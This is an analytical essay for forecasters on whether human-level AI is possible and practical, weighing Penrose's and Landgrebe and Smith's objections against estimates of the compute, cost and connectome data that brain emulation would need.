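Penrose's argument that the brain is uncomputable requires the collapse to follow a law that no program can calculate. None of the microtubule experiments tests this requirement, which is separate from the claim that quantum states last a long time in the brain. A forecaster could therefore become much more confident that the brain uses quantum states without becoming more confident that it is uncomputable. Decoherence also doesn't refute every quantum theory of the mind. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to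 Tegmark under the same title as his paper, describes a theory in which decoherence plays a constructive part, though that theory doesn't rely on quantum computation.

Another proposal, which needs no quantum mechanics, relies on the fact that synapses vary continuously in strength. In theory, a neural network whose connections have exact real-number strengths can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) reviewed this and other designs for machines more powerful than Turing's in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, and found that each relied on something unphysical, such as infinite time or infinite precision. The neural network gets its extra power from the infinitely many digits in each connection strength. There is strong evidence that the time needed to read each further digit from a physical quantity grows exponentially,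 and in a warm, noisy brain presumably only the first few digits would make any difference.

### The giant table of replies

All these arguments are about what happens inside the brain, but Aaronson's giant table of replies works as an answer whatever happens there. People often decide within seconds that someone has a mind, so his limit of 10^20 bits for the whole conversation is generous. It allows 40 billion bits a second for 80 years, enough for high-quality video as well as words.

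Only finitely many strings of 0s and 1s fit within that limit, so a finite table can hold the person's next move for every possible conversation. If the person could make any of several moves, the table could list the probability of each, rounded finely enough that no test would detect the rounding. A Turing machine with the table in its program could look up every move, so the behaviour is computable.

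The argument doesn't require anyone to know what belongs in the table. Even if the person's brain contained Penrose's uncomputable physics, there would be some correct entry for each conversation, and a machine with those entries would exist in the mathematical sense. The same is true of the halting problem. There is a correct list of answers for the first million programs, and some simple program prints it. Turing proved that no single program gives the right answer for all of the infinitely many cases.

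The table needs one entry for each string of at most 10^20 bits. That is about 2^(10^20 + 1) entries, or roughly 10^(3 × 10^19), a 1 followed by 30 billion billion zeros. Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. Even with one bit per entry, a table within this limit could cover conversations of only about 400 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary computer text.

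Even if a real test of a mind needs more than 10^20 bits, the number of possible conversations is still finite, provided the cosmological limit holds. If no observable process exceeds 10^122 bits, no conversation can either.

Penrose replied that he did not rule out a computer producing the right mathematical statements by chance, without understanding them. Aaronson calls this a retreat. Lucas and Penrose had promised a test that people pass and computers fail. If a computer can pass and the critic then wants to look inside it for understanding, the argument no longer depends on the theorems about computability.

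Aaronson thinks this leaves an opponent of AI with two options. They can grant, as Searle does, that a program could pass every behavioural test, but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Or they can claim that writing or running such a program would take astronomical resources. Anyone who claims that no program could pass has to give some lower limit on the resources needed.

### Could every such program be hopelessly inefficient?

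Aaronson thinks the claim that no program could pass the Turing test is trivially false, and that Penrose should instead have argued that the resources needed to pass grow exponentially with the length of the test. Those resources could be time, memory or the length of the program.

The conjecture is hard to reconcile with the brain. A brain doesn't grow exponentially during a conversation, so if the conjecture were true, the brain would have to be a physical device that no computer could imitate efficiently. Broersma and colleagues discuss the widely held thesis that no such devices exist, and the only exception they accept is the quantum computer. The conjecture is therefore most plausible, at least for ordinary computers, if the brain is a quantum computer. But the best-known advantage of quantum computers is in factoring large numbers, which people do very poorly.

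Aaronson looked for human abilities that might support the conjecture. An ability to quickly solve NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method, would be excellent evidence, but he sees no reason to believe people have it. People might instead be good at special cases that contain a pattern. For example, anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons don't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon in each. Given the same facts as a logical formula, the standard programs of 2011 tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. But a program that counted the pigeons would not have this weakness. To support the conjecture, someone would have to show that no efficient program could notice such patterns as well as people do.

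Nobody can currently prove the conjecture. As with P versus NP, a proof would have to cover every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. The Turing test also lacks a precise definition, since it depends on what human judges notice.

The opposite claim is just as far from proof. Proving it would require a program shown to match people as the test gets longer, without exponential growth in the computing resources it requires. Passing a test of one fixed length doesn't establish how those resources grow. Aaronson also doubts whether the test makes sense for conversations of unlimited length, because people can't have them.

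Even a proof might be of little use to a forecaster, because exponential growth can be slow. If the resources needed doubled with every bit, they would reach the limit of 10^122 after about 400 bits. If they doubled with every thousand bits, they would reach it after about 400,000 bits, or some 8,000 words of English. A machine that could talk like a person for 8,000 words before having to start again could still do a lot of work.

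### What this leaves for a forecaster

If HLMI is defined by behaviour and the program can be any size, the table makes human-level AI possible in principle almost by definition. The 1% answer that The Uncertain Future's makers attributed to Penrose for the website's opening question is then hard to defend. It makes sense only if "possible" excludes programs too large for the universe, in which case the answer already includes a judgement about computing resources.

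The same reasoning applies to any finite behaviour, so it gives no information specific to brains. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives another example of how little computability guarantees. His ideal agent is uncomputable, but he also describes a computable version that does at least as well as any agent within a given limit on program length and running time. At each step, it essentially tries every program up to the permitted length and uses the best. Even a limit of 1,000 bits, far too short for a useful program, allows as many candidates as a brute-force search for proofs of that length.

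A forecaster who takes Penrose or the quantum theories seriously should account for them when estimating how much computing power a brain simulation would need. A 5% chance that the brain relies on large shared quantum states, for example, is a 5% chance that ordinary computers will never be able to simulate it in full detail. Subtracting that 5% from the overall probability of HLMI would be a mistake, because engineers might build quantum hardware or find a design that does the same work without copying the brain. Even if the brain relies on uncomputable physics, people might learn to build a device that uses the same process.

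## Estimate the computing power a simulation would need

The computing power a brain simulation needs depends mostly on how much detail it includes. Describing each neuron with a few numbers takes far less computation than tracking every protein inside it. Nobody knows how much detail is enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, so estimates differ by many powers of ten. Most use FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored to a limited number of digits.

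### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels of detail for a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular scanned brain. Levels 1 and 2 treat the brain as a set of large modules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. The paper gives computing requirements for levels 3 to 10.

| Level | What the program keeps track of | Quantities to update | FLOPS | Storage in bytes |
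|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^15 | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^18 | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^26 | 10^19 |
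| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^27 | 10^20 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 | 10^30 | 10^21 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10^25 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

Each FLOPS figure is roughly the number of quantities to update, multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 3, 10^13 connections with one operation each, updated 100 times a second, require 10^15 FLOPS. At level 9, 10^21 quantities with 1,000 operations each, updated a million times a second, require 10^30. The computing power needed rises steeply because smaller parts are more numerous and also change faster. Going from level 8 to level 9 multiplies the quantities by ten and the updates per second by a hundred, so the simulation needs a thousand times as much computing power.

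Sandberg and Bostrom call these very rough figures "quite debatable". They printed 10^18 FLOPS for level 4, but their inputs (10^15 connections, ten operations, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10^19.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) summarises the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS, which leaves out the 10^43 for single molecules. It also quotes a storage range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The upper figure is almost certainly a misprint in the roadmap, because it is for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10^17 bits. Storing every molecule would still take about 2.5 × 10^27 bits, according to the roadmap's separate calculation for level 10.

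A simulation can leave out fine detail if a simpler rule can capture how that detail affects the larger parts. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, a program that imitates an old computer has to copy the bits in the computer's memory, but not the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting their large movements requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom think whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain also lacked it.

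In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants expected the cut-off to be somewhere in levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the figures for levels 4, 5 and 6 as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS. An informal poll of people interested in brain emulation is weak evidence, and the highest of these figures is still ten million times the lowest. The first emulation may also need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

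### Counting operations

Zanichelli and colleagues instead started from neuron models that researchers already use. They counted the arithmetic operations in a model's equations and multiplied by the number of neurons and synapses.

The simplest model considered here is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It tracks one variable, a voltage that rises with incoming current and gradually leaks away. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating one such neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model also calculates how ion channels open and close, which takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can divide a neuron into several compartments, each with its own channels, and the number of operations rises in proportion to the number of compartments.

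The report's more complex scenario uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. A rough calculation shows where the work would go:

1. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. With five compartments each and 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, they need about 4 × 10^17 FLOPS.
2. Suppose there are 10^14 synapses, and that each takes ten operations per update (an assumption for illustration). The usual time step is 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 updates a second, so the synapses need 10^19 FLOPS.
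3. The total is a little over 10^19 FLOPS, and the synapses account for about 96% of it.

The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also gives about 10^19 FLOPS for a human brain and 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 for a mouse brain. But the report itself gives about 10^14 for the mouse, based on 70 million neurons at 0.3 to 4 million operations a second each. It's unclear why the two mouse figures differ by a factor of 50 to 100. The human estimates differ too. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the report's lead author, Schons, estimates 1 to 10 million operations a second for a neuron and its synapses, which comes to only about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPS for 86 billion neurons. Estimates from a single project, for models of broadly similar detail, differ by a factor of up to 100.

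Even 10^19 FLOPS may not be enough for a useful emulation. The scenarios leave out glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits respond. They also leave out lasting changes in synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories. It might answer questions about its past, but it could not learn a new procedure at work, so it would probably fail any definition of HLMI that requires doing most jobs. Highly detailed models might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

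### Memory and data transfer

A computer that is fast enough to run the simulation may still lack the memory to hold it or the bandwidth to move its data. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and bandwidth more serious limits than processing speed for brains the size of a mammal's.

According to their website, a human brain model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US government laboratory, has over 5.4 petabytes, so the model would fit. The mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes, a thousandth as much. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips could do the arithmetic for the mouse model at the report's lower estimate, but each chip holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to seven of them.

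Splitting a model between chips adds another delay, because signals from neurons on one chip have to reach synapses on others. Every two years, chips' peak speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of memory access has grown 1.6-fold and that of data exchange between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, peak speed grows about 240-fold, memory access tenfold and data exchange fivefold. If data transfer is the bottleneck, extrapolating from FLOPS alone will therefore give too early a date. Schons reports that the connections between about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) limited a basic human-scale model to 1/120 of real speed, so one simulated hour took five days.

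Programmers could reduce both the arithmetic and the traffic by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, rather than 10,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. The saving shrinks when many densely connected neurons fire at once, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their state changes continuously.

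### Computing power for the brain's tasks

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, rather than how much is needed to simulate one. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

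Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOPS is lower than most simulation estimates because the software only has to match the brain's performance, not copy its internal processes. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers in a few operations, but simulating the brain of someone who multiplies them mentally would take vastly more. So Carlsmith could be right even if a simulation needs 10^25 FLOPS, and his estimate doesn't show that anyone could afford a simulation.

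Carlsmith's estimate also doesn't include the resources needed to produce the software, which may be very hard to create. His example is an image-recognition program that took about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but about 10^19 to train.

Carlsmith compared four methods. The one he trusted most estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform its tasks, and gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. Another scales up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose function computers can already approximate. A third is based on how much information the brain can move between its parts, but he did not check those estimates.

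The remaining method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), is that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If it performs at most one useful operation per erased bit, matching its performance takes at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOPS.

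Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, but he doubts that the true requirement is above the limit. If he is right, a simulation at 10^30 FLOPS would use nearly all its computation on details that don't affect what the person says or does. Researchers might still have to simulate those details if they couldn't tell which ones to leave out.

### Comparison with existing supercomputers

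El Capitan performs roughly 1.5 × 10^18 floating-point operations a second (FLOPS). A simulation that needs 10^15 FLOPS would use less than a thousandth of that capacity, and one that needs 10^18 would use two-thirds. A simulation that needs 10^19 FLOPS would take about seven such machines, and one that needs 10^30 would take about 7 × 10^11.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, even the last number would be reached in about 30 years, with a machine 7 × 10^11 times faster than El Capitan.

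But they also found that the machines' power use doubled every year, which would multiply it by about a billion in thirty years. El Capitan draws some 30 megawatts, so its successor thirty years later would draw 3 × 10^16 watts. That is more than a thousand times humanity's present energy use and about a sixth of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so the trend will clearly stop long before then.

Most of the projected growth comes from using more electricity. If each year performance grows 2.5-fold while power doubles, performance per watt improves by 25%. With power fixed at El Capitan's level, reaching 10^30 FLOPS would take about 120 years. If power doubled every year for ten years, to about 30 gigawatts (close to the average electricity consumption of the United Kingdom), and then stopped growing, it would take about 90 years. Both estimates assume that efficiency keeps improving at the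 same rate throughout, which is doubtful. The limit on power matters little for a simulation that needs 10^19 FLOPS, because growth at the observed rate would reach that level in about two years.

El Capitan's speed is measured using 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, while AI supercomputers' speeds are usually measured using 16-bit numbers, which hold about three. A chip can perform many more 16-bit operations than 64-bit ones in a second, so applying the AI growth rate to El Capitan's speed mixes two units. A tenfold correction would shift the date by only two and a half years, which matters little for the 10^30 estimate but does matter for the 10^19 one.

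Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit operations, so the fairest comparison for their human brain model is an AI cluster such as xAI's Colossus. With 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, Colossus had a theoretical speed of over 10^20 16-bit FLOPS, about ten times what the model requires. However, 16-bit numbers hold only about three significant digits, which may not be enough because small rounding errors could build up over 10,000 updates a second.

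### From FLOPS to a price per hour

To compare a simulation with a worker, a forecaster has to convert FLOPS into a price:

1. Divide the FLOPS required by the speed that one chip achieves in practice. This gives the number of chips needed for the arithmetic.
2. Divide the memory required by the memory of one chip. Use whichever number of chips is larger.
3. Multiply by the price of renting one chip for an hour.
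4. Divide by the simulation's speed relative to a living brain. This gives the price per subjective hour.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOPS at 16-bit precision, and the LessWrong essay's estimate of $20,000 an hour for 10,000 of them implies a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A simulation at 10^19 FLOPS would need 10,000 chips at peak speed, also costing $20,000 an hour. But memory determines the cost here, because an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Holding 1 to 3 petabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 chips and cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour. If slow connections reduced the simulation to 1/120 of real speed, even the $25,000 version would cost $3 million per subjective hour.

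The next table assumes real-time speed and excludes memory and delays. Its third column shows how many times the price must halve to match a wage of $20 an hour. The last column uses a projection of how cheap conventional chips can ever become.

| FLOPS required | Price per hour at $2 per H100 | Halvings to reach $20 | Price per hour at the projected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $2 | None | 1 to 2 cents |
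| 10^18 | $2,000 | 7 | $14 to $23 |
| 10^19 | $20,000 | 10 | $140 to $230 |
| 10^22 | $20 million | 20 | $140,000 to $230,000 |
| 10^25 | $20 billion | 30 | $140 million to $230 million |
| 10^30 | $2,000 trillion | 47 | $14 trillion to $23 trillion |

The main uncertainty is how long the cost of computing power takes to halve. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom made two projections of when a $1 million machine would reach 10^18 FLOPS. The optimistic one, based on supercomputers, gave 2019. It was badly wrong, perhaps partly because it seems to start from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that cost about $100 million. The cautious one, based on ordinary computers, gave 2042 and implied that a dollar would buy about 1.5 × 10^9 FLOPS in 2024. El Capitan, which appeared that year, provides about 2.5 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar if priced at $600 million, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for such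 a machine.

In the cautious projection, computing prices halve about every 1.9 years. If that continued, the cost of running a simulation at 10^19 FLOPS would fall to a $20 wage in about 20 years, and at 10^22 FLOPS in about 40. An employer would also have to pay for any hours the emulation spent asleep.

### Too expensive today, or for ever?

A simulation that is too expensive today may become cheaper, but only up to a point. The last column of the table relies on a 2004 study, cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, in which DeBenedictis concluded that heat would eventually stop the progress of conventional chips, with the largest machines reaching between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. By then, one dollar a year would cover the electricity and a share of the purchase price for 5 to 8 × 10^12 FLOPS. That is about a hundred times as much computing per dollar as renting an H100 provides today.

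If the projection is right, a brain simulation that needs 10^18 FLOPS is too expensive today, but its price could fall to an ordinary wage. At 10^19 FLOPS, the price would stay above most wages. At 10^22 FLOPS, a simulation on conventional chips would always cost more than any employee, so it would never meet the price condition in the AI Impacts definition of HLMI.

MTAIR's definition has no such condition. A government spending $300 billion a year could eventually buy about 2 × 10^24 FLOPS, provided it could connect that many machines. That is enough to simulate the brain's electrical activity (level 5, 10^22 FLOPS), but not enough to simulate its chemistry as well (level 6, 10^25 FLOPS).

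Physics allows computers to be more efficient than conventional chips. Landauer's principle, which applies to computers as well as brains, implies that a room-temperature computer performing 10^30 operations a second and erasing one bit in each would need at least 3 gigawatts. A real operation on 16-bit numbers erases far more than one bit. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the machine would need at least 3 terawatts, close to the world's average electricity consumption. No known physical law rules out such a machine, though it is far beyond anything engineers know how to build.

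Simulating every molecule would take 10^43 FLOPS. Even if each operation erased only one bit, that would require 3 × 10^22 watts, more than 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less, but Sandberg and Bostrom reported that the best designs of the time still used about a hundred times the theoretical minimum. Of the requirements in the roadmap, only the molecular one justifies saying that a simulation will need too much power under any foreseeable physics.

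## Ask whether the model and the data can be obtained

A program that simulates a brain might exist and take little compute to run, yet be out of reach because nobody can find it. Kalai's hypothetical program, which passes the Turing test efficiently but takes exponential resources to discover, is an example. Similarly, a short program that contains the right 256-bit key can open an encrypted file in a fraction of a second, but finding that program without knowing the key would mean trying up to 2^256 candidates, or about 10^77, which is infeasible.

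People who want a program for the brain can measure a brain and copy it, work out equations for its behaviour, or train a program on examples of what people do, all of which are better than searching blindly. Critics have objected to all three methods, but their objections would show very different things if they were correct.

### How far emulation had come by late 2026

Copying a brain requires a connectome, which is a map of its neurons and the synapses between them, and recordings of how living neurons behave. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The table shows the state of progress that Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025.

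| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Largest or most complete simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten worms | About half | 136 neurons with a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second | Single circuits, such as 3,000 neurons involved in eye movements |
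| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Large parts of the brain, often without separating individual cells | 127,400 neurons without a body |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain's volume | Up to 1 million | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain's volume | Tiny samples, in hospital patients | Networks approaching human size, with simplified neurons |

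Computers can already run networks nearly as large as a human brain. But so little of a human brain has been mapped that programmers have to guess almost all of the wiring.

The worm's history suggests that a connectome alone is not enough. Researchers published the first one in 1986, after about 15 years of work, and no program yet does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started around 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm adds feedback from a simulated environment, so its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it.

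The fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a model of almost the whole fly brain, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and setting the strength of each connection by the number of synapses in it. They had to fit only one number, a scaling factor for all the synapses, which they chose so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. When the team compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, 91% were right. However, these predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood fairly well. The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

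The startup Eon Systems has since claimed that it connected a complete emulation of a fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model is based on Shiu's work and that Eon had not released the connection to the body, which is the new part. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The largest current mouse projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain, so Eon would presumably have to infer most of the wiring.

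A virtual animal that moves convincingly is weak evidence that its brain model is correct. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment that connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. An artificial neural network learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the model was, in Tuthill's words, "biologically meaningless".

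The same caution applies to the videos that spread in September 2026, after the release of a connectome of the male fly's central nervous system, which appeared to show virtual flies playing video games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one track and could not play others.

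Under a behavioural definition of HLMI, a biologically meaningless machine would still count if it could do the work. But if a trained network supplies most of its competence, the machine's success is evidence about machine learning and gives a forecaster little information about when people will be able to simulate brains.

### The cost of mapping a human brain

Money may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The true figures would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. But the cost per neuron has already fallen by a factor of 165, and another fall of that size would bring the cost of a human brain down to about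 $52 billion, which a government could pay.

Storing the images for a human connectome would also take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Compression can shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes).

### What a connectome lacks

Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry. A connectome made this way shows that one neuron connects to another, but not how strongly the first affects the second, which receptors the synapse contains or how easily the receiving neuron fires. It often misses gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and can't show the effects of chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different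 routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because of chemicals spreading beyond the synapses.

Recordings could supply some of the missing numbers, but nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, light scattering limits single-cell imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Mapping has no comparable limit because it uses preserved tissue, which can be studied for as long as necessary.

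Even a complete recording might not determine the model. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others that always fire together. Connection strengths of 2 and 3 would have the same effect as strengths of 4 and 1, so watching the three neurons couldn't show which is right. An experimenter would have to silence one of the two inputs. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 2 × 10^10 ordered pairs, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them are directly connected. If the other pairs have no important direct effects, about 2 million tests remain.

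Models that learn from recordings alone also need a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead, or some 14 seconds. With the type of network that improved fastest, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. Predicting two minutes of activity in a 300-neuron worm would mean predicting about nine times as far ahead. If the error has to fall ninefold to do that, it would take nearly five doublings, or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

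Zanichelli and colleagues consider this shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They propose studying small animals in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, to learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. Researchers could then apply those rules to a mouse or human connectome that includes molecular labels. An early test will use a zebrafish larva whose brain activity researchers have already recorded and whose connectome they are now tracing.

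Nobody knows whether rules learned from fish and flies will apply to people. If they don't, a human connectome might never become a working model. This is an objection to practical simulability, and how strong it is depends on the forecast's date. A forecaster who doubts that the data will exist by 2050 could reasonably have much less doubt about 2100.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument about models

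Landgrebe and Smith think that no date is late enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognition in software, which requires such a model.
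4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They call a system complex, rather than just complicated, when its parts evolve and depend on each other, energy keeps flowing through it, its behaviour depends on context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. Their examples include all living things and even turbulent water.

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith grant that such dynamics may be computable once known, but they don't accept that anyone can obtain the equations, the parameters and the initial state. They say this would require writing down the initial quantum state of about 10^26 particles that all interact, and describing the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them.

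That number assumes a simulation of every particle. A simulation at level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would have about 10^16 quantities to update, ten billion times fewer, though measuring even those is far beyond present methods.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith's more general reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin decides each round whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6.

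Averaged over many players, wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 average about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

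Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a program will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. If the process that generates the data keeps changing, a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings always change in this way, so no training sample can be adequate.

The gamble gives little support to this conclusion. It is non-ergodic in wealth, yet a program of a few lines can simulate it perfectly. The change in the logarithm of wealth each round is also ergodic, since its average is the same for one player over time as for many players at once. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. But their argument then depends on the absence of regular patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and they would need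 to show that human thought lacks the patterns that a useful model requires.

They also say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they regard the brain as entirely physical, they accept that a physical system can do this. Their claim has to be that people will never work out how the brain does it.

### Rapaport's reply

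Rapaport says the claim that complex systems "cannot" be modelled may mean either that no known mathematics can model them or that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They offer nothing comparable to Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. To support their claim that a sufficient revolution in mathematics will never come, they cite the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

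This reply matters less to a forecaster than to a philosopher. Someone who forecasts HLMI by 2060 needs a usable model by then, and one that mathematicians might discover in 2300 would come too late. If Rapaport is right, Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical obstacle, but a practical obstacle can still make a forecast for a specific date fail.

In his other, more useful reply, he doubts that human-level AI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers lack. They warn that a machine with an inadequate model of language might answer a cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, but people sometimes do both. A machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human abilities.

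Every model leaves things out, and so does a person's understanding of the world. Rapaport suggests that this may be necessary, because an agent that tried to take account of everything could never act. He doesn't show that any model people can build will be good enough to reach the human range, and he leaves open how large the gap between model and reality can be, which is a question for experiment. The fly model, with its single fitted number, shows that a very incomplete model can get some behaviour right, though feeding and grooming are much simpler than conversation.

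### Chaos and the difference between a forecast and an imitation

Rapaport quotes a passage from the book which claims that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a point about computational complexity, but it more naturally describes chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially with time.

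Suppose an error in a brain simulation doubles every tenth of a second, so that it grows about a thousandfold each second. An error of one part in a billion would ruin the prediction after three seconds, and measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only one second. If brains are chaotic in this way, nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular person will say next week.

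HLMI doesn't require that prediction. If a person could live through the same morning twice, with one ion in a different place, the two conversations at breakfast might differ, but both would be typical of that person. A simulation that produced a third, equally typical conversation would be just as capable of doing the person's job.

Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But an employee's brain also follows only one trajectory and works without a complete model of its environment.

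Chaos therefore makes an exact initial state less important, but good parameters are still necessary. A weather simulation can produce realistic storms without the exact position of every gust, but not if its value for the sun's heat is badly wrong. Similarly, a brain simulation whose synapses were all somewhat too strong might go into something like an epileptic seizure. A brain simulation would also need the lasting features of a brain that store knowledge and skills.

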